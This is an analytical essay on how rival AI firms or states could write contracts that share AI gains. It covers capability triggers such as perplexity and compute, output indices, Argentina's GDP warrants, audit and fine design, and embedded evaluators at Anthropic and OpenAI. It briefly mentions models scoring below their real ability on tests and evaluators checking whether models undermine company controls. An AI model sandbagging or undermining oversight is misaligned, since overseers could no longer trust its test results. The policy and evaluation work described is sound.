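Unlike an exam, this measure has no pass mark that every good model soon reaches, but the date of crossing a threshold is still hard to predict. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. The pace also determines how precise the test must be. An error of 0.01 equals more than five months of progress at the old pace but only about three weeks at the new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a small set of its own code.

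Companies would first have to agree on the units for measuring loss. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), they split text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one firm splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 170. If the first model's loss is 0.99 per token, the second's is 0.76, a difference that looks as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and a model capable of breakthroughs in mathematics. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this. The firms would also need a common text that neither had used in training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each firm currently measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

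Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code through rewards. Expressing perplexity in common units would not make it capture progress from later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls perplexity an excellent research tool but considers this omission a serious drawback when perplexity is used to set a limit.

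OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a composite index that Anthropic uses internally, while o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores only 137 against o3's 149. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), which gives these figures, notes that a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. If rival firms had owned these two models and tied payments to perplexity, the firm with the weaker model might have had to pay.

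Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress a perplexity trigger would miss. Among 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year at a given level of perplexity, while the best such models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. A perplexity trigger would therefore miss about half of their progress. The share could differ for the leading companies' private models, especially if a contract gave those companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

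A firm can also make its model look less capable by raising its perplexity. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because the model assigns Z zero probability, its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, although it may do everything else very well. A court would recognize this trick, but Kaplan thinks subtler changes to training could also raise perplexity with almost no loss of ability.

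### Training compute and drift

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and found thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25.

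Compute is an attractive trigger because chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers, and an inspector can estimate how much computation they have done. The parties must still decide what to count, and experts disagree about whether to include reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses to answer questions. A contract that counted only the first stage of training would miss capability gains made after that stage, as one based on perplexity would.

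Even a perfect count of training operations would become a worse measure of the abilities the parties care about over time. Suppose training a model to do a junior accountant's job takes 10^26 operations today, so the parties set the trigger there. If better algorithms and data cut the requirement to a third each year, the same ability will take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in two years. A firm could then sell AI accountants using a model trained with one-ninth of the trigger amount and owe nothing.

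The contract could lower the threshold by a factor of three each year. If the requirement fell by a factor of five a year instead, the threshold would be almost five times too high after three years. Regular reviews would track progress better. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for a yearly meeting in Geneva and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. But in a sharing contract, each revision would be a new negotiation, and the parties would know better each time who is ahead.

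Scholefield and colleagues use a compute threshold as the trigger in their own proposal, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above the threshold, developers would face audits of their models, security and management, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The parties to a sharing contract could copy this two-step design, using compute to choose which models to test and the test results to determine whether anyone owes money. They would not have to test every small model, but they would miss an efficient model that stayed below the threshold.

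### Accuracy or verifiability?

In a July 2026 paper, Finke considers a similar choice in reverse, namely what should have to happen before states relax a limit on AI development. Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they capture whether the danger has passed, whether states can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

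No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedent, but it scores low on accuracy because the level of danger doesn't depend on the date. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations scores high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability and low on precedent. The absence of AI accidents is easier to verify but only moderately accurate, since today's systems may be safe even if stronger ones would not be.

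For a treaty among NATO members and China, Finke ranks accuracy first, then national freedom, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A larger American lead would strengthen the case for putting accuracy above verifiability, assuming the leading state mainly wants to reduce the danger. Because nobody can yet write precise conditions, Finke suggests that the states set up an organisation to propose them within five years. A limit tied directly to capability might be better in principle, but no one has a definition of capability levels that would withstand determined attempts to evade it.

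A sharing contract should probably give verifiability more weight than a safety limit does. Ending a safety limit too soon could be catastrophic, whereas a payment that falls due a year early transfers money from one firm to the other. Two firms can accept a crude milestone if they sign while neither is ahead, but once one of them has crossed it, that firm can argue that the milestone is too crude to require payment.

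## AI-driven output as the index

Two firms that distrust capability milestones could instead tie payments to what AI earns or produces. They would have to choose whether to count profit, revenue, GDP or an estimate of the output due to AI.

Suppose a hospital pays an AI company $1 million a year for a system that replaces billing clerks who cost $5 million. Running the system costs the company $600,000 in chips and power. An accountant can find the company's $1 million in revenue and $400,000 in profit in its books, but the effect on GDP depends on what the clerks do next. If they find other work that produces $4 million, GDP rises by about $3.4 million, after subtracting what other businesses could have made with the chips and power. If they stay unemployed, GDP doesn't rise.

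AI-driven output is the difference between what the economy produces and what it would have produced without AI. Statisticians can estimate actual output, but nobody can observe what output would have been without AI. Some clerks might have changed jobs anyway, and a hospital might have found cheaper software. This attribution problem is worse for a whole country.

### Estimating an economy without AI

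*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's public economic model to estimate how much the boom in data centres has changed the US economy. Furman chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers.

Americans spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, or 2.5 percent of GDP. About half of this, 1.3 percent of GDP, is above the 2015–2022 trend. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which add nothing to US output. Higher interest rates also hold back other investment, such as housing. In the model, the buildout alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The stock market boom that came with it has made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total to 0.6 percent.

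If a treaty required the United States to pay other countries 10 percent of its AI-driven output, US negotiators could defend any of these figures.

| What the treaty counts | Share of GDP | Amount | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending on data centres and equipment | 2.5% | $840 billion | $84 billion |
| Only the spending above trend | 1.3% | $440 billion | $44 billion |
| The rise in GDP from the buildout | 0.3% | $100 billion | $10 billion |
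| The rise in GDP including the stock boom | 0.6% | $200 billion | $20 billion |

All four leave out any increase in productivity from using AI, the gain most people would want such a treaty to share. Furman sees signs of an increase but calls them debatable and not large.

The choice of baseline also affects the estimate. Panday and Gruenwald, writing for S&P Global, compared spending with its 2011–2022 trend and included software, research and power construction. They found that US GDP was about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025, more than a year before the quarter for which Furman estimates 0.3 percent.

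Simple growth accounting gives a much larger figure. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's earlier calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth. Furman warned against concluding that the economy would otherwise have barely grown. Without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the lost growth.

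Productivity figures are just as open to dispute. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that US output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. A measure that corrects for how hard firms were using their existing workers and machines grew by 0.07 percent. A country seeking payment would cite the first figure and the country that owed it would cite the second, although neither isolates AI's effect. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

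The contract could name a model, such as the Federal Reserve's, and the assumptions to use with it. Anyone could then rerun the model and get the same estimate, so the estimate would be verifiable in a narrow sense, though not necessarily accurate. Furman calls the Federal Reserve's model plausible but "not the definitive truth", and its equations rest on decades of data from before advanced AI. If AI changed how the economy works, the contract would hold the parties to an estimate that neither believed.

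### When prices fall faster than sales grow

Revenue avoids this problem because it requires no comparison with an imaginary economy. But revenue can fall while AI becomes more useful, if prices drop fast enough. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

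Suppose a company sells a billion such answers at the first price, for $300 million. At the second price, it sells 100 billion for $40 million. Its customers get 100 times as many answers, but the payment to a laggard entitled to a share of revenue falls by 87 percent.

A real company would also sell newer and more expensive models, so its total revenue might well rise. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks only roughly reflect what customers pay for. Still, they find that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66 percent a quarter, compared with 32 percent a quarter two years later. One possible reason is that the first company to reach that level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

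For a contract between rivals, this is partly an advantage. A firm with a long lead can keep its prices high, so it earns a lot and owes a lot. In a close race, competition passes most of the gains to customers, and neither firm owes much. Payments based on revenue or profit therefore work a little like the lead-based payment in the first example of firms A and B. But revenue and profit are poor measures for a treaty that aims to share everything AI produces, because customers' gains don't appear in company accounts.

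GDP covers those customers but has its own gaps. A commentary from the IMF (2026) argues that GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution because they count huge capital outlays, and understate its wider effects because they miss productivity gains elsewhere. Companies often treat the cost of training a model as a running expense, although the model may be useful for years. If statisticians counted that cost as investment, measured GDP would rise without anyone producing more.

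### Moving profits and patents

Profit seems the natural index for firms. The Windfall Clause uses it, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a test for AGI based on $100 billion in profit. However, O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms could avoid payment through "strategic accounting practices".

One such practice is to move intellectual property. Suppose firm A makes a $50 billion profit from its model and owes B 20 percent of it, or $10 billion. A transfers the rights to the model to a subsidiary abroad, which then charges A $40 billion a year to use it. A's own profit falls to $10 billion and its payment to B falls to $2 billion, although the group earns as much as before.

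The contract can prevent this by using the group's consolidated worldwide profit, in which payments between subsidiaries cancel out. It would also have to cover a sale of the model to a separate company with the same shareholders. Countries have no such consolidated account, so when a company moves its patents from one country to another, output appears to move with them.

Ireland is the best-known example. In July 2016 its statistics office announced that real GDP had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015. This was because a few multinationals had moved valuable intellectual property into Irish companies and aircraft leasing companies had moved assets to Ireland, not because the country's factories and offices had become a quarter more productive. Goods that contractors made abroad using that intellectual property now counted as Irish output.

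The jump raised Ireland's expected contribution to the EU budget by a few hundred million euros a year, because each country's contribution depends largely on its gross national income (GNI). GNI starts from GDP and subtracts, among other things, the profits that belong to foreign owners. This subtraction should have removed most of the distortion, but GNI still rose by almost 19 percent because the companies set aside part of their income to cover the declining value of their patents. That part counts as depreciation, not profit, so it stayed in Ireland's GNI even though Irish residents mostly never received it.

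The statistics office responded with a modified GNI that leaves out the depreciation on relocated intellectual property and leased aircraft. A treaty on AI gains would need a similar adjustment from the start. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are easier to relocate than a factory. If American companies assigned their models' weights to Irish subsidiaries, US GDP could shrink on paper, which would reduce what the United States owed under the treaty.

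### How much AI income would a government need?

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) asks how capable AI would have to be before a government could collect enough of the income from AI to fund a broad benefit. The benchmark is a payment of $12,000 a year to each American adult, which would cost 11 percent of GDP.

The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. Machines and software can do 42 percent of them, and people do the rest. Better AI raises productivity only on the tasks that are already automatable. Human work remains a bottleneck because more of one task cannot easily replace another. The government can afford the benefit if

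Θ × (1 − c) × R ≥ B

where R is the income from automated capital as a share of GDP, c is the part of that income that goes on running AI and complying with regulation, Θ is the share of the remainder that the government collects, and B is the cost of the benefit as a share of GDP. R rises with AI's productivity. Solving for productivity gives the threshold.

Nayebi sets c at 60 percent and Θ at 14.5 percent, the effective rate of US federal corporate tax. AI would then have to be about 5.6 times as productive on automatable tasks as automation is today. If the government collected a third of the income, the threshold would fall to 3.2. For a benefit of 5 percent of GDP, the threshold would be about 3.3 at the 14.5 percent rate and 1.9 if the government collected a third.

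If costs take 60 percent of gross AI income, a 14.5 percent tax on the rest gives the government 5.8 percent of the gross. To raise 11 percent of GDP, it would need AI income of 190 percent of GDP, which is impossible in a single economy however good its AI becomes. At a one-third tax rate, it would need 83 percent of GDP, which is possible but would leave little for wages. The smaller benefit would require AI income of 38 percent of GDP at that rate. The model therefore supports collecting more of the income more strongly than it supports any particular capability threshold.

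Profit shifting matters here because it lowers Θ. The threshold would also be hard to use as a trigger. Nayebi suggests measuring AI's productivity sector by sector, on a fixed set of tasks, relative to the level of automation before AI, which again requires estimating what would have happened without AI.

### Argentina's GDP warrants

GDP's great advantage over estimates of AI-driven output is that governments already publish it. Even so, when Argentina promised payments based on its GDP, a dispute over one year's figure lasted more than a decade.

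After defaulting, Argentina restructured about $94 billion of debt, and its creditors lost roughly 75 percent. Some of them thought its growth forecasts were too low. To make the exchange more attractive, Argentina gave creditors who accepted it a security, often called a GDP warrant, that would pay if the economy beat the forecasts. It issued the first warrants in 2005 and more in 2010, and they run until 2035. *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (Popplewell, 2024), the Court of Appeal judgment on the euro version, sets out the terms.

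A table in the contract listed a base case for GDP in every year from 2005 to 2034. Argentina owed a payment for a year only if three conditions held:

- real GDP, which removes the effect of inflation, was above the base case for that year;
- real GDP had grown faster that year than the base case;
- total payments stayed within 48 percent of the security's face value.

The holders would then share 5 percent of the amount by which GDP exceeded the base case, in current prices.

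Real GDP values each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year. The table used 1993 prices. Because economies change, international guidelines recommend a new base year every five to ten years. Besides updating prices, a new base can bring in new products and give industries different weights. In March 2014, Argentina's statistics institute switched to 2004 as the base year, starting with GDP for 2013. Leaving inflation aside, the change raised measured GDP by about 27 percent. It also changed growth rates, drastically in some years. Growth in 2008 was 6.76 percent on the old base and would have been 3.10 percent on the new one.

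The contract anticipated a new base year and supplied a formula for adjusting the table:

adjusted base case = original base case × (GDP in new prices ÷ GDP in 1993 prices)

The dispute was about which year's GDP belonged in the fraction. Argentina calculated the fraction once, from 2012 figures, and applied it to every later year. This kept base-case growth for 2013 at 3.22 percent. Actual growth in new prices was 2.93 percent, so Argentina announced it owed nothing. The investors thought each year needed its own fraction. GDP in new prices then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the result is the same as if Argentina had never stopped using 1993 prices. On this reading, Argentina owed €1.33 billion.

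Each reading had arguments in its favor. Argentina pointed out that the investors' version tied payments to 1993 methods for 30 years and could require a payment during a recession. The experts agreed that no statistical office in the world had kept an old series going in this way. The investors replied that Argentina's version would let it influence its own debt by choosing when to change the base year. Its statistics institute was under the economy ministry, and choosing a single unusual year could distort the base case long afterwards. But the IMF had been pressing Argentina to update its methods because it thought they overstated GDP.

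Mr Justice Picken of the High Court in London ruled for the investors in April 2023 because the formula's wording plainly required a new fraction each year. The investors had also accused Argentina of calculating GDP in bad faith, but he did not need to decide that. The court added interest from December 2014, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment against the Republic of Argentina for EUR 1.330 billion* (2023). Argentina had to deposit €310 million before the Court of Appeal would hear its case, Mondaq reported. It lost that appeal in June 2024, and the UK Supreme Court later refused to hear a further one.

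Aurelius Capital and other funds that held dollar warrants under New York law also sued over the same year. In 2024 Loretta Preska, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled for Argentina because the funds had not followed the contract's procedure for bringing a claim. The investors in London had won the right to a judgment in their own names. The promises in the two cases were nearly identical, and the reason for the different results had little to do with GDP.

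Argentina didn't pay the London judgment promptly either. Maza wrote in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (June 2026) that the country still had to resume talks over the judgment and also faced new claims. The analyst Sebastián Maril now considers the judgment a debt to finance and no longer a legal problem, according to Noticias y Protagonistas' *Sebastián Maril* (2026).

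Part of the trouble came from a cliff like the one in the lump-sum schedule, since €1.33 billion depended on a growth gap of 0.29 percentage points. Paying in proportion to the excess, with no separate growth condition, would have lowered the stakes. The parties could also have asked for several years of figures calculated with both the old and new base years, and used the average ratio between them. An AI treaty would need such a rule even more than Argentina did, because a base year from before advanced AI would soon stop reflecting the actual economy.

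### Swapping shares of GDP

Argentina's creditors could only receive money, but contracts can also require each side to pay the other, depending on growth. In *Macro Markets* (1993), the economist Robert Shiller proposed that countries insure one another through markets in claims on national incomes. Countries that grew faster than expected would pay those that grew slower than expected. He and Stefano Athanasoulis used decades of national income data to work out which groups of countries had the most to gain, and concluded that even a few such contracts could bring large benefits. Athanasoulis and Eric van Wincoop later calculated that if 49 countries fully shared the uncertainty in their growth over 35 years, the gain would equal a permanent 6.5 percent rise in the consumption of traded goods. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that every country shares all of this risk and always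 pays what it owes.

Such a swap largely sidesteps the attribution problem. The parties agree on a forecast at signing and measure everything against it, so nobody has to estimate a world without AI later. Suppose two states expect GDP of $40 trillion and $30 trillion in ten years, and each promises the other 10 percent of any amount above its forecast. If a state falls short, it receives 10 percent of the shortfall instead. The net payment from A to B is

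10% × [(A's GDP − 40) − (B's GDP − 30)]

| What happens | A's GDP | B's GDP | A pays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gains most from AI | $60 trillion | $30 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Both gain equally from AI | $50 trillion | $40 trillion | nothing |
| AI changes little, but B suffers a war | $40 trillion | $20 trillion | $1 trillion |
| A gains from AI, but a financial crisis cancels the gain | $40 trillion | $30 trillion | nothing |

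The last two rows show basis risk, the chance that the index moves differently from what the parties care about. In the third row, A pays a trillion dollars although AI has done nothing for it. In the fourth, A has pulled ahead in AI and pays nothing. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the deal. States that want insurance against any bad luck would welcome the payment after a war, but those that want to share only the gains from AI would not. A might also suspect that B had brought the war on itself.

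Adding countries to the comparison would reduce this risk. If both economies usually move with those of, say, Japan and Germany, the contract could adjust the forecasts for a worldwide slump, but not for a war that affected only B.

### An index for firms and an index for states

For two firms, gross profit across the whole group is probably the best of these measures. It is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the product, so research spending doesn't reduce it. Suppose a firm has $100 billion in revenue, $40 billion in direct costs and $50 billion in research spending. Its gross profit is $60 billion and its operating profit is $10 billion. If it spends another $10 billion on research, its operating profit falls to zero, but its gross profit doesn't change. Gross profit also excludes gains on shares in other companies, which could have made Alphabet owe money under the Windfall Clause.

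The firm could still try to label research computing as a running cost, so the contract would need to specify how to divide the bill for chips and power. Counting the whole group's gross profit covers a firm that uses its best model internally, if that use raises sales or lowers running costs, but it also includes profits from ordinary business. The parties could limit this basis risk by sharing only gross profit above a forecast agreed at signing.

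Two states would do better to base a swap on national income, using a modified measure like Ireland's averaged over several years. Company profits are a poor guide to what a country gains, because many of the benefits go to customers and many of the shareholders live abroad. A direct estimate of AI-driven output would be closer to what the states want to share, but US figures differ eightfold depending on the definition. National income is also an estimate, and the state that would owe the money usually compiles it.

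## Detecting a hidden or faked outcome

A state that compiles the figures for its own debt has a reason to keep them low. Likewise, a firm may hide a strong model if passing a capability test costs it money, or fake a pass if passing earns it money.

A false claim of success is easier to expose than a hidden success, because the firm has to produce a model and an auditor can repeat the test. A firm that denies having a strong model produces nothing, so the auditor has to search for a model that may not exist. Sharing terms that require the winner to give something up depend on this harder search.

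Hiding a model also costs a firm the money it would have earned by selling it. If sales would earn $8 billion a month, a firm that hid the model for the last six months of a contract would avoid a $30 billion payment but lose $48 billion. The temptation is greater for a firm that wants to keep the model to itself anyway, for instance to speed up its own research.

### Which reports to audit

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) worked out which reports are worth checking when checks are expensive. In the model, one party has an uncertain income that only it can see without a costly audit. Before the income arrives, the two parties agree how much the first will pay the other at each level of income and which levels will lead to an audit.

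Suppose the parties agree that the first will pay 30 if its income is high and 10 if it is low, with no audits. The first party will always report a low income. All unaudited reports must therefore lead to the same payment, and the parties need audits only for reports that would lower the payment. The reduction must also exceed the cost of the audit, or the first party would rather pay in full.

A bond works much like this. The company pays its lenders a fixed sum unless it declares bankruptcy, and outsiders examine its books only if it does. How often the parties audit depends on what an audit costs. In one of Townsend's examples, when audits are free, the parties check every report and share the risk fully. As the cost of an audit approaches the amount it saves, they stop auditing and share nothing.

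Under a contract that charges whoever passes a capability test, a firm can avoid payment by saying nothing. Townsend's result suggests reversing the default. On an agreed date, each firm would owe the other $30 billion unless an audit showed that it had no model able to pass. If neither firm asked to be audited, the two debts would cancel. If only A had such a model, B would ask to be audited and A would pay. The auditors would then examine the firm that was behind, which has fewer secrets worth stealing, and the leader could pay without being inspected. A dishonest leader could still ask to be audited and try to fool the auditors.

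A payment that depends on the size of the lead needs more checking. When each firm sees only its own income, the payment can't vary with a firm's income unless someone has audited that firm. Both firms would therefore have to be audited whenever they wanted a payment other than the default.

Townsend shows that randomly auditing reports that lower a payment can work better than auditing all of them, because the threat of an audit keeps people honest and each skipped audit saves money. Audits can be less frequent when the penalty for lying is harsher.

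### How large the fine must be

Suppose hiding the outcome saves a firm t, auditors catch it with probability p, and a firm they catch pays t plus a fine F. Honesty costs t for certain, while hiding costs p(t + F) on average. A firm that cares only about the average will be honest if

p(t + F) ≥ t, which means F ≥ t(1 − p)/p

In the race between A and B, a firm that finishes far ahead gains $100 billion. It owes $20 billion under the flat share and $32 billion under the payment based on its lead. The table gives the smallest fine, in billions of dollars, that would stop it from hiding the whole debt.

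| Chance of being caught | Fine on a debt of 20 | Total if caught | Fine on a debt of 32 | Total if caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 22.2 | 3.6 | 35.6 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 32 | 64 |
| 25% | 60 | 80 | 96 | 128 |
| 10% | 180 | 200 | 288 | 320 |

With a 25 percent chance of detection, a debt of 20 requires a fine of 60. The leader could just about pay the total of 80 from its gains, but it could not pay the total of 128 required for a debt of 32. A payment based on the lead insures the firms better than a flat share but requires better detection. If a firm can lose at most 100, the chance of catching it must be at least 32 percent, compared with 20 percent under the flat share.

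The fines can be somewhat smaller if the leader fears losing everything. If it values its wealth at the square root of its amount, as in the earlier example, a 25 percent chance of detection requires fines of about 47 and 59. The leader could afford either fine, though the larger would leave it with only 9 of its 100.

Few contracts could impose such fines. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the loss it is supposed to compensate. Finke assumes that a great power would risk little besides its reputation by breaking an AI agreement with another state.

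When the fine has a ceiling, so does the payment that the contract can secure. Rearranging the condition gives

t ≤ pF/(1 − p)

With a 25 percent chance of detection and a maximum fine of 20, the parties can rely on honest reporting only for debts up to about 6.7. With no fine, a leader that gets caught pays only what it already owed, so it can expect to gain by hiding unless detection is certain.

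The firms could make a larger penalty collectable by placing shares with an independent trustee before the race. If the winner were worth $1 trillion, 8 percent of its shares would cover the 80 in the table. Shares work better than cash because they gain value if the firm wins, and the firm can still spend its cash on chips. The trustee would need to be somewhere the winner couldn't easily pressure it.

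More auditing is the other obvious remedy, but it may not achieve much. The chance of detection, p, is the chance that auditors look multiplied by the chance that they find the model when they look. If both are 50 percent, p is 25 percent, and looking every time raises it only to 50 percent. Four independent checks, each with a 25 percent chance of success, would catch a firm 68 percent of the time and reduce the required fine on a debt of 20 to about 9. Real checks would probably catch fewer firms than that, because a method of concealment that works against one check is likely to work against the next.

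Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. If auditors instead accuse an innocent firm 5 percent of the time, a total penalty of 80 costs that firm an average of 4, and the firm might be the laggard that should have been receiving money. Heavy fines are therefore suitable only when the evidence rarely implicates the wrong firm.

### Models that stay inside the company

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If a company did so for safety reasons, it would never have to pay under a contract that counted only released models, and it wouldn't have to lie.

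Rivals sometimes learn what an internal model can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Mills also links unreleased models to security incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But a company chooses when to publish a proof, and it could wait if publishing might cost it $30 billion.

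Employees could also report a hidden model. If 200 people know about it and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. A contract could raise that chance by protecting informants and paying them, say, 1 percent of any money recovered, which would be $300 million on a $30 billion debt. A tip would tell auditors where to look, but they would still have to find the model and test it. A model can score below its real ability, so a failed test is weaker evidence than a pass.

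### Auditors inside the companies

Outsiders have already examined internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment covered one month and concerned the risk from misaligned AI agents. It did not assess whether a company had reached a milestone.

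Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release miss dangers that arise during training and internal use. Testing late could also lead to the wrong payment. If the leader owes $5 billion for each month of its lead, and an auditor first sees the leader's model three months after the model could have passed, the auditor will miss $15 billion that the leader owes.

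Anthropic now hosts evaluators between releases. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does. Six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

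A METR team had by then spent two months at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's work at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. For the main benchmark index, the 95 percent interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace.

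Suppose a contract had required Anthropic to pay once its rate of progress doubled. METR's eleven weeks inside the company would not have settled whether it owed the money. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave speedup factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

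Giving auditors better access would only partly solve this, because the company itself may not know the answer. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

This kind of uncertainty gives a company some choice in how it describes its results. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*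 (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. No payment depended on these estimates. If $30 billion did, a firm would have a much stronger reason to emphasize that 1.97 is below two.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Conclusions alone might be enough for a contract between rivals, at least until someone disputed the result. The laggard needs a trustworthy answer about whether the leader has passed the milestone, and it can get that without learning the leader's training methods. The leader would be unlikely to sign if an audit would reveal those methods.

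Audits are cheap. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a person-year, which would cost around $500,000 even at $1 million a year each. The larger drawback is that audits expose secrets, which makes rivals poor auditors of each other. Ehsan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies reached the contract stage of a deal for mutual safety tests, then dropped it for unknown reasons. Ehsan notes that a tester could use a stronger model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A neutral auditor could run the same tests without competing for the same customers.

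The harder problem is making sure the auditor is neutral. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its authority. Earlier arrangements gave the company even more control. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a rival owed billions would hardly accept an auditor whose findings the leader could block.

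A contract could improve on this by having both firms choose and pay the auditor, with neither able to dismiss it alone. The firms would have to write most of the rules themselves. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

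OpenAI's programme shows why access rules matter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's team has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

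Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's controls. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). By December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

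In a sharing contract, the auditors' right to report limits on their access would be useful only if those limits had financial consequences. The contract could treat a model as having passed the test if the leader refused to show it to auditors. Otherwise, a leader could avoid a $30 billion debt by restricting access until the auditors had to report that they couldn't tell whether the model had passed.

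### Chips and inspectors between states

A state is unlikely to let a rival's auditors work in its laboratories, so most proposals for monitoring AI treaties begin with chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22.

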